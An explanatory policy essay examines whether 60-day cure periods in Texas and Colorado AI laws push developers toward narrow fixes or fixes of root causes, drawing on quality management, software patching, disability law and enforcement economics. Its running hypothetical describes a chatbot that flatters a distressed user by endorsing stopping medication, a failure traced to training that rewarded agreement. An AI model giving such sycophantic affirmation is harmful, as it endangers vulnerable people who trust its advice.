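# Cure periods in AI law: do they lead developers to fix the reported case or the underlying cause?

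## What a cure window is, and what it means to fix a cause

A cure period gives someone accused of violating a law a set time to fix the violation before they can be penalized. American consumer and privacy laws included cure periods before any AI law did. Texas and Colorado have now each put a 60-day cure period into an AI law. In those 60 days, a company may change only the behavior that someone complained about, or it may fix whatever in the system caused that behavior and could cause more of it.

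A cure window is the period after formal notice in which fixing an alleged violation prevents or limits liability. A cure is whatever counts as correcting the violation under the statute or in the regulator's judgment, and an engineer might not call it a repair.

### From complaint to closure or suit

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, sets out the whole process, starting with a complaint. The attorney general must keep an online form through which consumers can report a suspected violation. After receiving a report, the attorney general may issue a civil investigative demand, which is a compulsory request for information made before any lawsuit. The demand can cover the type of data used to train the system, the system's known limitations, the metrics the company uses to judge the system's performance, and the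 company's monitoring after release. A high-level description is enough for several items, though the attorney general may also request other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation.

If the attorney general concludes that the company has broken the law, the company receives a written notice, which must identify the provisions it allegedly violated. The attorney general does not have to explain in the notice why the system failed, and may not know at this stage.

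After giving notice, the attorney general cannot sue for 60 days. The company can use the time to dispute the allegation, repair the system or negotiate. Bayer (2025), a mediator in Texas, argues in *Mediation Before the Storm* that the period suits mediation, since the two sides could agree on corrective measures and a timetable before any lawsuit. Bayer concedes that 60 days is short.

To close the matter, the company must cure the violation and send the attorney general a written statement of cure, with documents showing how it did so and an assurance about its internal policies. According to Bayer, the attorney general then decides whether the cure is good enough. If it is, no action follows. If the company has not cured the violation in time, the attorney general can sue for civil penalties and an injunction. A company that later breaches its statement can also face penalties.

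The Texas window is mandatory, so the attorney general must wait 60 days whatever the violation. Where a window is discretionary, the enforcer can give one company time and sue another immediately. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, combines the two approaches. The attorney general must give a company notice and 60 days to cure a violation only after judging that a cure is possible, and need not give a window to a company that violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. If a violation comes to light during an enforcement action, the court may treat a cure within 60 days of written notice as a mitigating factor, which can reduce the company's liability without ending the case.

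A bare promise of leniency is looser still. In October 2026, the Colorado attorney general's office told businesses that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they came into compliance. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions, and asked that the rules themselves include a notice-and-cure mechanism.

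Cure windows also differ in how long the right to use them lasts. The Texas Legislature set no expiry date. In Colorado, the right to cure expires on January 1, 2030, three years after the act takes effect. An expiry date makes sense if the window is meant to help companies learn a new law, but less sense if it is meant to get defects repaired, because new defects will keep turning up after 2030.

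### A chatbot and three ways to repair it

Suppose a person in distress tells a chatbot that they have become a burden and plan to stop taking their medication and stop seeing their family. They say they want to hear that this is the right decision, and the chatbot tells them it is. A relative finds the conversation and complains. Suppose also that agreeable answers earned higher ratings during the model's training, so it generally agrees with users too readily. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

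The reported case is the specific behavior that the notice describes, in this example the conversation. The underlying cause is the defect in training that produced the reported case and can produce others.

The developer could add a rule that catches messages worded like the one in the complaint and returns the number of a crisis line. This is quick to do, but a person who says the same thing in other words would still get the old answer.

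Or the developer could filter the topic. A second program would screen conversations for signs of distress or talk of stopping treatment and send those users a prepared reply. Rewording a message would then defeat the safeguard much less often. But the model would still agree too readily on topics the filter doesn't cover. It might tell a user that putting their savings into an obvious fraud is a sound plan, or confirm another user's belief that the neighbors are spying on them.

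The developer could also change the training so that answers no longer get high ratings just for agreeing with the user. If this works, the bad advice about medication, savings and neighbors should all stop.

Blocking the phrasing is a narrow fix because it stops the reported case but leaves the underlying cause in place. Filtering the topic is also narrow, though it stops many more cases. Changing the training is a broad fix only if it removes the underlying cause, so that variants stop too. A variant is a different failure from the same cause, such as the advice about savings. A developer that retrains for two months and ends up with a model that agrees slightly less often has not made a broad fix, even though it has done more work than one that installed a filter.

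Neither state's law fits this example well. The Texas ban on encouraging self-harm applies only to systems that someone developed or deployed with that aim, and a developer whose model is merely too agreeable probably had no such aim. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the Colorado bill, describes a law about automated decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit, rather than advice from a chatbot. Still, this kind of behavior now worries officials. *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026) describes a letter in which 42 attorneys general warned that "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs may violate consumer protection law. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists crisis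 intervention protocols among their shared themes.

### Corrections, corrective actions and complete patches

Quality managers have separate words for the two kinds of repair. ISO 9000 is the vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization publishes for quality management. It has the term "nonconformity" for any failure to meet a requirement. In the 2015 edition, as ANSI's *Cause Analysis and Corrective Action* explains, a correction is an action to eliminate a nonconformity that someone has detected. A corrective action is, in the wording that ANSI's *Corrective Action vs. Preventive Action* quotes, an "action to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity and to prevent recurrence". (A new edition, ISO's *Quality management* (2026), replaced the 2015 text in May 2026 and modified some definitions, so the current wording may differ.)

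Reworking a faulty product is a correction, while training the staff who made it or buying a better instrument is a corrective action. The 2015 edition allows a correction to come before, alongside or after the corrective action, so a company can do both. For the chatbot, blocking the phrasing is a correction and changing the training is a corrective action.

Software security has a finer distinction, from Project Zero, a Google team that studies vulnerabilities attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone calls a patch correct if it no longer allows any exploitation of the vulnerability, and comprehensive if it applies that fix everywhere it is needed, covering all the variants. A complete patch is both. Attackers can often reach one vulnerability by several paths. A patch that blocks only the path in the sample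 exploit is then not even correct, and Stone observed that vendors often release such patches.

Microsoft's repairs to the old JavaScript engine in Internet Explorer failed in both ways. The engine's garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, failed to keep track of certain variables, so an attacker could make the browser use memory it had already freed. Microsoft's patch for an attack that became known in September 2019 was not correct, because the original demonstration still worked on a patched machine. A second patch in November fixed that flaw and one variant, but it was not comprehensive. By January 2020 attackers were exploiting the same kind of flaw through another set of variables, and the demonstration code needed only small changes to trigger it.

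By these standards, blocking one phrasing of the request is not a correct fix, because the chatbot gives the same answer when the request is reworded. A topic filter that caught every rewording would be roughly correct but still not comprehensive. The comparison with software is loose, because an engineer can usually point to the lines of code that contain a vulnerability, while a model's tendency to agree has no such location and comes in degrees.

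### How far back the cause goes

What counts as the cause depends on how many times one asks why. Quality managers use a technique called the five whys. They ask why a failure happened, then why that happened, and so on until they reach something the organization can act on. Five is a rule of thumb, and ANSI notes that the questions can branch, since a failure often has more than one cause. For the chatbot, the chain might run as follows, with answers invented for illustration.

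| Question | Answer | Fix at this level | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the user receive this advice? | No rule caught the message | Block the phrasing | The same request in other words |
| Why did no safeguard catch other wordings? | Nothing screened for distress | Filter the topic | Bad advice on other topics |
| Why does the model give such advice at all? | Training rewarded agreement | Change the training | The next model, if the company trains it the old way |
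| Why did the company release it? | Company policy required only good user ratings | Change the release policy | Defects that the new checks miss |

The topic filter is a broad fix if the cause is a missing safeguard for distressed users, but a narrow one if the cause is the model's training. Retraining is a broad fix for this model. It is still a narrow fix for the company, because the company may build its next model the same way and have the same problem again.

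Ordinary software has these levels too. In August and September 2019, outside researchers reported two similar memory errors in the code that plays protected media in Chrome. A third, which attackers had exploited on Android, was reported in April 2020. An engineer can treat each error as a mistake in particular lines of code, but Stone took the August report as at least an early sign that the component managed its objects' lifetimes badly and needed a closer look.

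A developer and a regulator can agree on every fact about a repair and still disagree about whether it was broad, because they have different causes in mind. For the chatbot, it is sensible to judge the repair against the training, the deepest cause within the product itself. The larger claim that a company's policies needed to change requires evidence about more than one model.

### When a narrow fix is the right one

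A narrow fix is often the right first step. ANSI describes corrections as a way to stop a nonconformity from continuing while analysis of its cause goes on. If a chatbot gave a distressed user a harmful response, a developer that waited for a retrained model before blocking the phrasing would put other users at risk. Blocking the phrasing does no harm as a stopgap, provided that someone goes on to look for the cause.

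A narrow fix can also be enough. If the complaint had been about a wrong digit in the crisis-line number in one prepared reply, correcting the digit would cure the violation, and retraining the model would achieve nothing. A careful company would check its other prepared replies and perhaps stop there, consistent with ANSI's advice that corrective action should be proportional to the impact of the failure.

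A single complaint doesn't show whether a fault is isolated. The reported conversation looks much the same whether the fault came from an unusual combination of words or from a tendency that runs through the whole model, so someone has to test similar prompts to find out. The distinction can also matter legally. Crenshaw asked Colorado to define "knowing" and "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected noncompliance, as opposed to isolated errors. Under such a rule, a company would have good reason to describe its fault as isolated, and the attorney general would need some way to check.

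### Before notice and after it

Arguments about cure windows tend to mix two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a window weakens the incentive to prevent violations before any notice arrives. A company that expects to cure its first violation without penalty may spend less on testing before release. In ISO 9000 terms, this question concerns preventive action, which removes the cause of a nonconformity before it happens.

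The other question is whether a window leads a company to make a narrower fix after notice than the same company would have made without one. At this point the violation has already occurred, and the company is choosing between a correction and a corrective action. If a developer facing an immediate lawsuit would also have blocked only the phrasing, the window did not make its fix narrower.

A cure window can affect prevention and the breadth of fixes differently. One developer might skip testing for excessive agreement because it expects to have a cure window, then retrain the model thoroughly after receiving notice. Another might test carefully but miss one failure, then block the reported phrasing because it cannot retrain in 60 days. To study prevention, a researcher would compare how often violations occur under laws with and without cure windows, including unreported violations. To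 study the breadth of fixes, the researcher would examine what companies changed after notice and whether variants of the failure came back.

Both questions arise when a variant appears after a cure. An enforcer might treat the advice about savings as a new violation and grant a renewed window, a fresh period to cure a variant of something the developer has already cured. The developer that blocked only the phrasing would then face little consequence for stopping there, and would have little reason to look for the next variant before someone complained.

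## The case that cure windows reward narrow fixes

Critics of cure windows have argued against them mostly in letters and testimony about privacy and disability law, and only recently about AI. They focus on prevention and say less about what kind of fix a company makes after notice, though some of their arguments depend on the kind of fix.

### Attorneys general and consumer groups

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave a business 30 days after notice to cure an alleged violation before the attorney general could sue. In 2019 Xavier Becerra, then the attorney general, sponsored a bill to remove that right. Hannah-Beth Jackson, the senator who carried the bill, called the right a "get out of jail free card". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 561 (Jackson)* (2019), includes Becerra's argument that the right "potentially incentivizes companies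 to break the law as a business decision". A company could expect its violation to go undetected for some time, and expect a repair after detection to cost less than obeying the law from the start. Companies that had paid to comply early would then be at a disadvantage.

Becerra was writing about prevention, but one step in the argument is about narrow fixes. An obvious way to make a repair cheaper than compliance is to fix less.

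Consumers Union, the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, was already worried about detection when California was drafting the act. It wrote in its *Letter to California Lawmakers on Consumer Privacy Act* that consumers can't see many bad privacy practices, so a company might ignore the law and stop only once someone found out.

In the Consumer Federation of America's *Opposition to 2SSB 5026* (2021), Susan Grant testified against a Washington State privacy bill with a similar right to cure. The bill did not define "cure", and Grant argued that a promise not to repeat the violation was too little where a company had profited from it or harmed consumers. Grant also expected a cured case to leave no precedent, and possibly no public record of the warning letter. That secrecy could benefit a developer with a defective model, because outsiders who don't know what the first notice described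 can't recognize the next failure as a variant.

Advertising trade groups argued the reverse to the California committee, calling the cure period a "powerful way to incentivize businesses to quickly adjust their practices". The opposite effect was more likely, according to the committee's analysis. Neither side had data, because the act had not yet taken effect and records of what companies did under privacy cure periods came later. In November 2020, California voters approved a new version of the law without the right to cure, as Grant told the Washington committee.

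Officials differed on how far to limit cure rights. At a hearing on an earlier version of the Washington bill, the state attorney general's office suggested a sunset, according to Covington's *Washington State Hearing on Latest Privacy Bill Highlights Competing Interests* (2021). Montana's legislature voted unanimously to remove the right from its privacy law, as Inside Privacy reported in *Montana Passes Amendments to Consumer Data Privacy Act* (2025). Vermont's attorney general, Charity Clark (2025), in *Written Testimony Regarding Data Privacy*, asked legislators to strike a cure period from a privacy bill or leave its use to the attorney general. Clark's office already had discretion over whom to sue, and rarely sued a company that it could bring into compliance out of court. Clark was therefore objecting to a compulsory window. Under Clark's preferred system, many companies would still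 repair a violation without paying a penalty, but they could not count on that beforehand.

The broadest statement of this case is *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), in which sixteen state attorneys general, California's privacy agency and Hawaii's consumer protection office opposed a federal privacy bill. The bill had a 45-day cure period for all violations, with no sunset. The signatories described it as "encouraging businesses to delay compliance with the law until approached by enforcers". The bill also left out civil penalties in suits by states, so a company that ignored its notice would have had less to fear.

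Critics in Colorado have applied this argument to AI law. A task force's draft replacement for the state's 2024 AI law included a right to cure of up to 90 days. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of both the old law and the new bill, compared this provision to a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). Rodriguez's bill cut the window to 60 days and made it expire in 2030. Some witnesses at the bill's first hearing also criticized the window and said that people should be able to sue because the attorney general's office has limited resources, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026).

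Rodriguez argued that by 2030 people building this technology should know whether they are making the disclosures the law requires. Adam Burrows of the investment firm Range Ventures objected that a startup founded two years from now might not know which disclosures apply to it (Colorado Politics, *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence*, 2026). Both were discussing how long companies need to learn the law, not defects that turn up later.

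### The disability-access bill

The clearest objection to a window tied to the reported case comes from disability law. Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires businesses open to the public to be accessible. H.R. 620, a 2017 bill, would have required a person who encountered an architectural barrier to send written notice before suing. The owner would have had up to 60 days to respond, and the person might then have had to wait another 120 days to sue, according to the American Physical Therapy Association's *Bill to Weaken ADA Met With Strong Opposition From Senators* (2018). The House passed the bill in February 2018, but it never became law.

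Disability groups made the prevention argument. In a letter from 236 organizations, the Consortium for Citizens with Disabilities (2017) wrote that the signers knew of no other law that let businesses "discriminate with impunity until victims experience that discrimination" and explain the rules to the businesses. Paralyzed Veterans of America argued in *PVA Letter to House Leadership* (2018) that any notification scheme would lead businesses to delay. The National Council on Disability, a federal agency, also advised against the bill in *NCD Letter to House Leadership Advising Against H.R. 620* (2018).

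The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund's *Overview of Concerns with H.R. 620* and the ACLU's *Myths and Truths About the “ADA Education and Reform Act”* (2018) also point out that the bill would have required a business owner only to make "substantial progress" in removing the barrier described in the notice.

Suppose a restaurant has a step at its entrance and a restroom grab bar that is too short. A wheelchair user who cannot get in sends a notice about the step, and the owner starts building a ramp. The next wheelchair user gets in by the ramp, finds that the grab bar is too short, and has to send a second notice and wait again. The underlying cause is that nobody checked the building against the access standards, and a notice about the step gives the owner no reason to do that.

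However, much of this was already true without the bill. In *Duckworth ADA letter protecting the rights of people with disabilities* (Duckworth, 2018), senators opposed to H.R. 620 noted that Title III does not allow damages. A person who wins gets the barrier removed and attorney's fees, and the ACLU explained that the claim over a barrier disappears once the business removes it. The restaurant could already have built the ramp and ignored the grab bar. H.R. 620 would have removed the threat of an immediate lawsuit and its legal fees.

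The Consortium's own evidence raises a similar difficulty. The Consortium complained that businesses were still denying access almost 27 years after the ADA became law, but the ADA had no cure window during that time. Weak penalties can apparently lead to late and narrow repairs even without a cure window, and a law that has both gives companies two reasons to wait.

### Why a company might stop at the reported case

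The simplest reason to fix only the reported case is that doing so ends the legal danger from that notice. Under California's rule for consumer lawsuits over data breaches, a business could avoid statutory damages if it cured "the noticed violation" and stated that no further violations would occur. Spending more to fix the underlying cause would give it no extra protection against that notice. The required statement does give the business a reason to fix the cause, since it could owe damages for each breach of the statement. The strength of that reason depends on whether a variant of the original violation counts as a breach.

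Advocates of stricter AI laws also sometimes write duties around the reported case. In March 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) proposed amendments to a Maryland chatbot bill. An operator would have three days to review a user's complaint and, if the chatbot broke the rules, adjust its safeguards to prevent "any further production of the reported output" (EPIC, 2026). An operator could read that as an instruction to block one output. The proposal created a duty to answer complaints rather than a right to cure, and it also required operators to test the safeguards at least every six months, which might catch variants of that output.

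The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom gave a more general account of the problem in a 1991 paper on multitasking. They studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may teach what is on the test and neglect curiosity or clear writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer who cares about the unmeasured tasks may do better with weak rewards, or even a fixed wage.

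An attorney general who receives a statement of cure can have someone type the reported message into the chatbot again. Measuring how readily the model agrees with people in general is much harder. If the case closes when the reported message gets a safe answer, the developer will have its engineers fix the response to that message. There is some precedent in privacy law, where companies have turned audits and assessments into a "managerial box-checking exercise", according to Hartzog, Richards and colleagues in *Against AI Half Measures* (2025). They were criticizing procedural rules in general, though, not cure windows.

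In the multitasking argument, effort moves away from the unmeasured task only if the two tasks compete for the same time or money. If retraining were the easiest way to stop the reported answer, checking that answer would get the cause fixed too. This seems unlikely with a chatbot, because a filter is usually easier.

The deadline is a third reason to choose a narrow fix. A developer can reliably add a filter in a day or two. Retraining a model and testing the result takes longer and may fail, and a developer that hasn't finished when a 60-day window closes can be sued. Google's Project Zero has complained about superficial patches from software vendors, who often work to deadlines too.

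The critics want fixes to be both faster and more thorough, and these aims conflict. Disability groups thought 180 days was far too long, and Rodriguez cut Colorado's window from 90 days to 60. Both had good reason to want violations to end sooner, but a shorter window makes it more likely that developers will have time only for a narrow fix. Abolishing the window doesn't give them more time either, since they can then be sued immediately.

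### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how these incentives combine. Suppose the chatbot developer has just received its first notice. Retraining the model, a broad fix, would cost 8 units of money, while a narrow fix that stops one reported case would cost 1. The penalty for a violation is 12. The same underlying cause can also produce four variants, each with a 0.5 chance of being reported later if the cause remains. Retraining would prevent any reports of these variants, but without it the developer should expect two.

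If the enforcer grants a renewed window for each variant, the developer never pays a penalty. It pays 1 to fix the reported case and expects to pay 1 for each of two more:

1 + 2 × 1 = 3

Since 3 is less than 8, the developer makes narrow fixes and leaves the model as it is.

Now suppose that the enforcer penalizes variants. Each later report costs the developer a penalty of 12 as well as a narrow fix:

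1 + 2 × (12 + 1) = 27

Retraining, at 8, is now much cheaper. The developer could instead block the reported case now and retrain only if a variant turns up. The chance of at least one more report is about 0.94, so this plan has an expected cost of 1 + 0.94 × (12 + 8), or a little under 20. That is less than 27 but still well above 8.

So a developer that gets only one window per cause makes the broad fix after a notice. It chooses differently before any notice arrives. Suppose the developer already suspects the defect, and there is a 0.6 chance that someone will report a first failure. It can retrain now at a cost of 8 or wait to see whether a report comes.

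| Rule | Cost of retraining now | Expected cost of waiting | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No window | 8 | 0.6 × (12 + 8) = 12 | Retrains now |
| One penalty-free notice per cause | 8 | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 | Waits, then retrains if notified |
| A renewed window for each variant | 8 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | Waits, then makes narrow fixes |

Limiting the developer to one window per cause restores the incentive to make the broad fix after notice, but not the incentive to prevent the problem beforehand. The middle row also quantifies Becerra's complaint about honest businesses, since a developer that retrains early pays 8, while a competitor that waits pays 4.8 on average.

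### Where the answer changes

With renewed windows, the broad fix saves the developer money only if it costs less than 3. More reports would not raise that threshold by much. Even if users were certain to report all four variants, the narrow fixes would cost 5 in total, still less than the 8 for the broad fix. A larger penalty would not help either, because nobody ever pays it.

When the enforcer penalizes variants, any penalty above 2.5, a little under a third of the cost of retraining, makes the broad fix cheaper than a series of narrow ones. The chance of being reported matters more than the size of the penalty. If each variant has less than about a 13% chance of being reported, the developer again does better with narrow fixes, even with a penalty of 12. Consumers Union's point about invisible practices applies most strongly here. People notice some chatbot failures at once, but someone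 who gets bad advice from an agreeable chatbot may be pleased with it and not report it.

Low reporting also limits what abolishing the window can achieve. Without a window, the developer in the example retrains early only if the chance of a first report is above 0.4. At 0.3, waiting costs 6, so the developer waits. Becerra was right that a low probability of detection makes a cure right worse, but a company that expects nobody to notice may break the law whether or not it has a cure right.

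With one free notice per cause, the developer waits whatever the penalty, because the expected cost of waiting is 8 multiplied by the chance of a report, which is never more than the 8 that early retraining costs. Early retraining is worthwhile only if the repair gets expensive enough after release, perhaps because customers have built products on the model. At a 0.6 chance of a report, a late repair would have to cost more than about 13.3.

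Suppose retraining takes longer than the 60-day window. A developer that only retrained would miss the deadline and pay 8 + 12 = 20. Blocking the reported case within the window and finishing retraining afterwards would cost 9 in total, if no variant is reported in the meantime. When variants bring penalties, a series of narrow fixes would cost 27, so the developer does both. If each variant instead gets a new window, the developer stops after the narrow fix. In this example, the short deadline leads the developer to make the narrow fix first, but whether it also retrains depends on how variants are treated.

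Real penalties may be much smaller relative to the cost of the repair. In Texas they are $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each uncurable one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas’ New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. If retraining a model costs a million dollars, the penalty for one curable violation per variant is far below the threshold of a third. If a court counts every harmful conversation as a separate violation, the total could quickly exceed that threshold.

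### What the example leaves out

Private lawsuits would push the developer to make the broad fix early. Oregon's law on companion chatbots lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation from January 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). In the example, retraining would be worthwhile even with renewed windows if private claims cost the developer more than 2.5 per reported variant. But a legislature can also require a cure window before private suits, as H.R. 620 would have done.

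Colorado's cure window applies only to civil penalties, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, so the attorney general can ask for an injunction without waiting for the window to end. Because a judge might order changes to the model, the developer also has some reason to make them first.

Reputation usually favors the broad fix as well, since a second embarrassing failure of the same kind looks worse than the first. This pressure is weaker if notices and cures aren't public, which was one of Grant's worries. Many engineers would also dislike leaving a known defect in a product, and they may argue for repairs that the law doesn't require. The example leaves this out because it treats the developer as one person who considers only money.

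The argument also leaves out the enforcer's budget. Some economists argue that warnings let an agency handle more cases for the same money, which would raise the chance that a report leads to action. Developers would then have less reason to wait, but if the first notice carries no penalty, retraining early would still not be worthwhile.

Uncertainty about the cause favors narrow fixes. The example assumes that a repair costing 8 units works, but a real developer may retrain the model and still have one that flatters people. If variants bring penalties, retraining is worth trying as long as its chance of success is above roughly 27%. With renewed windows, retraining is the worse choice even if it is certain to work, and the risk of failure makes it worse still.

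The enforcer may not know the cause either. Suppose the developer has cured the complaint about medication, and a user then reports that the chatbot praised a fraudulent investment. The attorney general would have to show that both answers came from the same defect in training before treating the second as a variant. Otherwise, the attorney general may have to give notice again, and a law that allows one window per cause would work in practice like a law with renewed windows.

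## The case that cure windows get more problems fixed

Supporters of cure windows care most about how many violations companies repair, and how soon. An attorney general's office can sue only a few companies, and a thorough repair at the end of a three-year lawsuit doesn't help the people the system harms in the meantime. Supporters therefore expect many notices, even with some imperfect cures, to do more good than a few lawsuits.

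### Sponsors, trade groups and a think tank

Giovanni Capriglione, the Texas representative who sponsored the state's AI act, said in IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* that "we provide sufficient time for someone to go in and fix their violation," and a company that fixes the problem avoids penalties. He gave the example of an insurer whose AI tool wrongly refused to cover 5,000 homeowners, and said the insurer could be liable for each refusal. At the act's minimum of $10,000 per curable violation, that comes to $50 million, which gives the insurer a strong reason to act within 60 days. The insurer could reverse the 5,000 refusals or repair the tool, and Capriglione did not say which would count as fixing the problem.

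In Colorado, Cameron Onumah of the American Innovators Network called notice to cure a "critical Band-Aid" for an industry adjusting to new rules, according to TSS Colorado's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026). Onumah was thinking particularly of small developers whose products will be used by much larger companies, and asked the sponsor to drop the 2030 sunset.

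Other groups mainly want to prevent private lawsuits. The Texas Public Policy Foundation praised the Texas bill for protecting against expensive lawsuits (*TPPF celebrates passage of HB 149 out of the Texas House*). Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce about another state's AI bill, objected that private rights to sue have a long record of abuse, especially against small businesses. The technology trade group CCIA wanted an attorney general to oversee compliance, so that businesses could ask for guidance and show good faith.

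The fullest argument comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper by Goldberg and Hansen for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to moderate Democrats. Both are also lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm best known for defending companies. They write that when an AI system makes an error, state investigators usually start by finding out where and how it arose. If a developer was not complicit in a user's wrongdoing, the state can let it "correct the model to stop such risks from recurring". Private lawyers, by contrast, "sue first and ask questions later". Goldberg and Hansen therefore expect an investigation followed by a chance to cure to produce more repairs, and repairs that reach the underlying cause.

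### Why a notice might achieve more than a suit

Some invented numbers illustrate the argument from limited staff. Suppose an attorney general's office has 2,000 hours of lawyers' time a year for AI cases. A lawsuit takes 1,000 hours, and a notice with its follow-up takes 20, so the office can bring two suits or send 100 notices. Even if only one notice in ten led to a broad fix, the notices would produce ten broad fixes and the suits at most two. An office that spent all its time on notices could not sue anyone who ignored them, so a more realistic mix is one suit and 50 notices, which would still produce five broad fixes from the notices alone.

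Texas has also made it easy to open an investigation. The attorney general can do so after a single unsworn complaint and doesn't need reasonable suspicion, as Ferraro and Saber (2025) explain in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*. The two lawyers expected many companies to come under review because of the act, but few to be punished.

Because of the same staff shortage, some of the Colorado witnesses concluded instead that people should be able to sue. TSS Colorado reported that one of them, the computer scientist Jed Brown, expected violations on a "massive scale". A small office is a reason to prefer cure windows only if private suits would work less well, or if the legislature has already ruled those suits out.

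Supporters also expect companies to be more open about what went wrong if they do not face an immediate penalty. Bayer proposes that the company and the attorney general exchange technical summaries and compliance plans in confidence before mediation. In the chatbot example, the developer could explain that training had rewarded the chatbot for agreeing, which the attorney general could not have learned from one conversation. Bayer accepts that confidential settlements must not hide systemic harms and suggests that the state publish anonymized summaries of the results.

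But a developer that names its training as the cause makes it easier for the attorney general to treat the next complaint as a variant and refuse a second cure window. Penalizing variants made the broad fix worthwhile in the worked example, but it also gives developers a reason to keep quiet about the cause.

Notices can also clarify a vague duty. Goldberg and Hansen give the example of an AI tool that writes discriminatory insurance contracts. The attorney general's office could examine how the company produced the contracts, say whether the process was lawful and explain how to change it. A published consent order (a settlement that a court or agency can enforce) would then show other insurers what the state expects. A private exchange of letters would inform only one company, so this benefit depends on publicity, which Grant feared cured cases would lack.

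A simpler argument is that a company given a cure window can spend on engineers what it would otherwise have spent on lawyers, though the window doesn't require it to do so.

### Warnings first, penalties later

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the best-known academic argument for starting gently in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, then criminal charges, and may finally revoke the company's license. If the company begins to cooperate, the regulator treats it more mildly again. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that punishing companies at the first mistake would turn willing ones into opponents, and that persuasion works best when companies can see severe penalties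 higher up the pyramid.

Texas has some of these upper levels. Ferraro and Saber note that a company with a state license can lose it and pay up to $100,000 on top of the ordinary penalties. The version of the bill that a House committee approved also set a penalty of $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continued, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 149*.

An enforcement pyramid also requires the regulator to treat a second offense more severely than the first. The Texas cure period applies to every violation, so a developer that has already cured three variants of a failure may get another 60 days for the fourth, unless the new failure breaches one of its earlier statements. Colorado's exception for knowing or repeated violations is closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's model, which supports offering a first cure period but gives little support for renewing it.

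In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington reached a similar conclusion by considering a regulator that cannot raise penalties above a fixed maximum. *A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) summarizes his result that such a regulator can enforce more efficiently by sorting companies according to their records and giving recent violators more inspections and harsher penalties. A company then has reason to comply both to avoid the immediate penalty and to stay out of the stricter group. It may therefore comply even when doing so costs more than the penalty for a single violation.

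Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer tested this idea in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), a study of how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the Clean Air Act. The agency subjects repeat offenders to closer scrutiny and steeper fines. The economists used plants' records to estimate how costly plants found fines, scrutiny and investment in pollution control. When they simulated a system without escalation but with the same overall fines, the damage from pollution was 164% higher. The figure comes from a model rather than an experiment, but the model includes plants' decisions to invest in cleaner equipment, which is much closer to a broad fix than closing a case is.

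### How warnings keep a small agency in control

Many agencies give a warning before the first penalty, even though this seems to let a company violate the rules once without punishment. Norway's pollution authority normally sends a violator a letter and seeks prosecution only if the company still fails to comply. *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) offers an explanation for such warnings based on the agency's budget.

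In one model of enforcement, an agency spreads a prosecution budget B over n violators. The more it spends on a case, the higher the penalty it obtains, up to the legal maximum. Companies compare that penalty with C, the cost of complying. If there are few violators, the agency can spend enough on each case to push the penalty above C, so complying is cheaper. If there are many, it can spend only a little on each, penalties fall below C, and violating is cheaper. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, full compliance and no compliance.

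Nyborg and Telle give an example in which compliance costs 1,000 companies $20,000 each, and every dollar the agency spends on a case leads to $2 in penalties. The agency must therefore spend $10,000 to deter a single violator. If all 1,000 companies are violating, it needs $10 million to bring them all back into compliance.

Suppose, to extend the example, that the agency has $100,000. The penalty for each violator is then

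2 × $100,000 / n

which is at least $20,000 as long as no more than ten companies violate. Now let each company have a 1% chance of violating by mistake. The agency should expect ten mistakes a year, and the chance of more than ten is about 42%. With eleven, the penalty drops to about $18,200. Companies that expect the same penalty next year will then violate on purpose, and the agency loses control.

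If the agency warns companies first, it needs to prosecute only those that don't correct their mistakes. If 1% of the warned companies don't, the agency should expect 0.1 prosecutions a year, and the chance of needing more than ten is practically zero. Warning first saves the budget for companies that ignore the warnings, and every company knows that the agency can afford to punish it.

This is a good argument for warning companies that make honest mistakes, but it applies less well to AI defects. In the model, the agency inspects every company in every period and notices every violation, so a company gains little by waiting for a warning. Nyborg and Telle caution that warnings may be less useful where detection is the main difficulty. An attorney general who relies on complaints has that difficulty, especially when users like a chatbot's bad advice and so are unlikely to complain about it.

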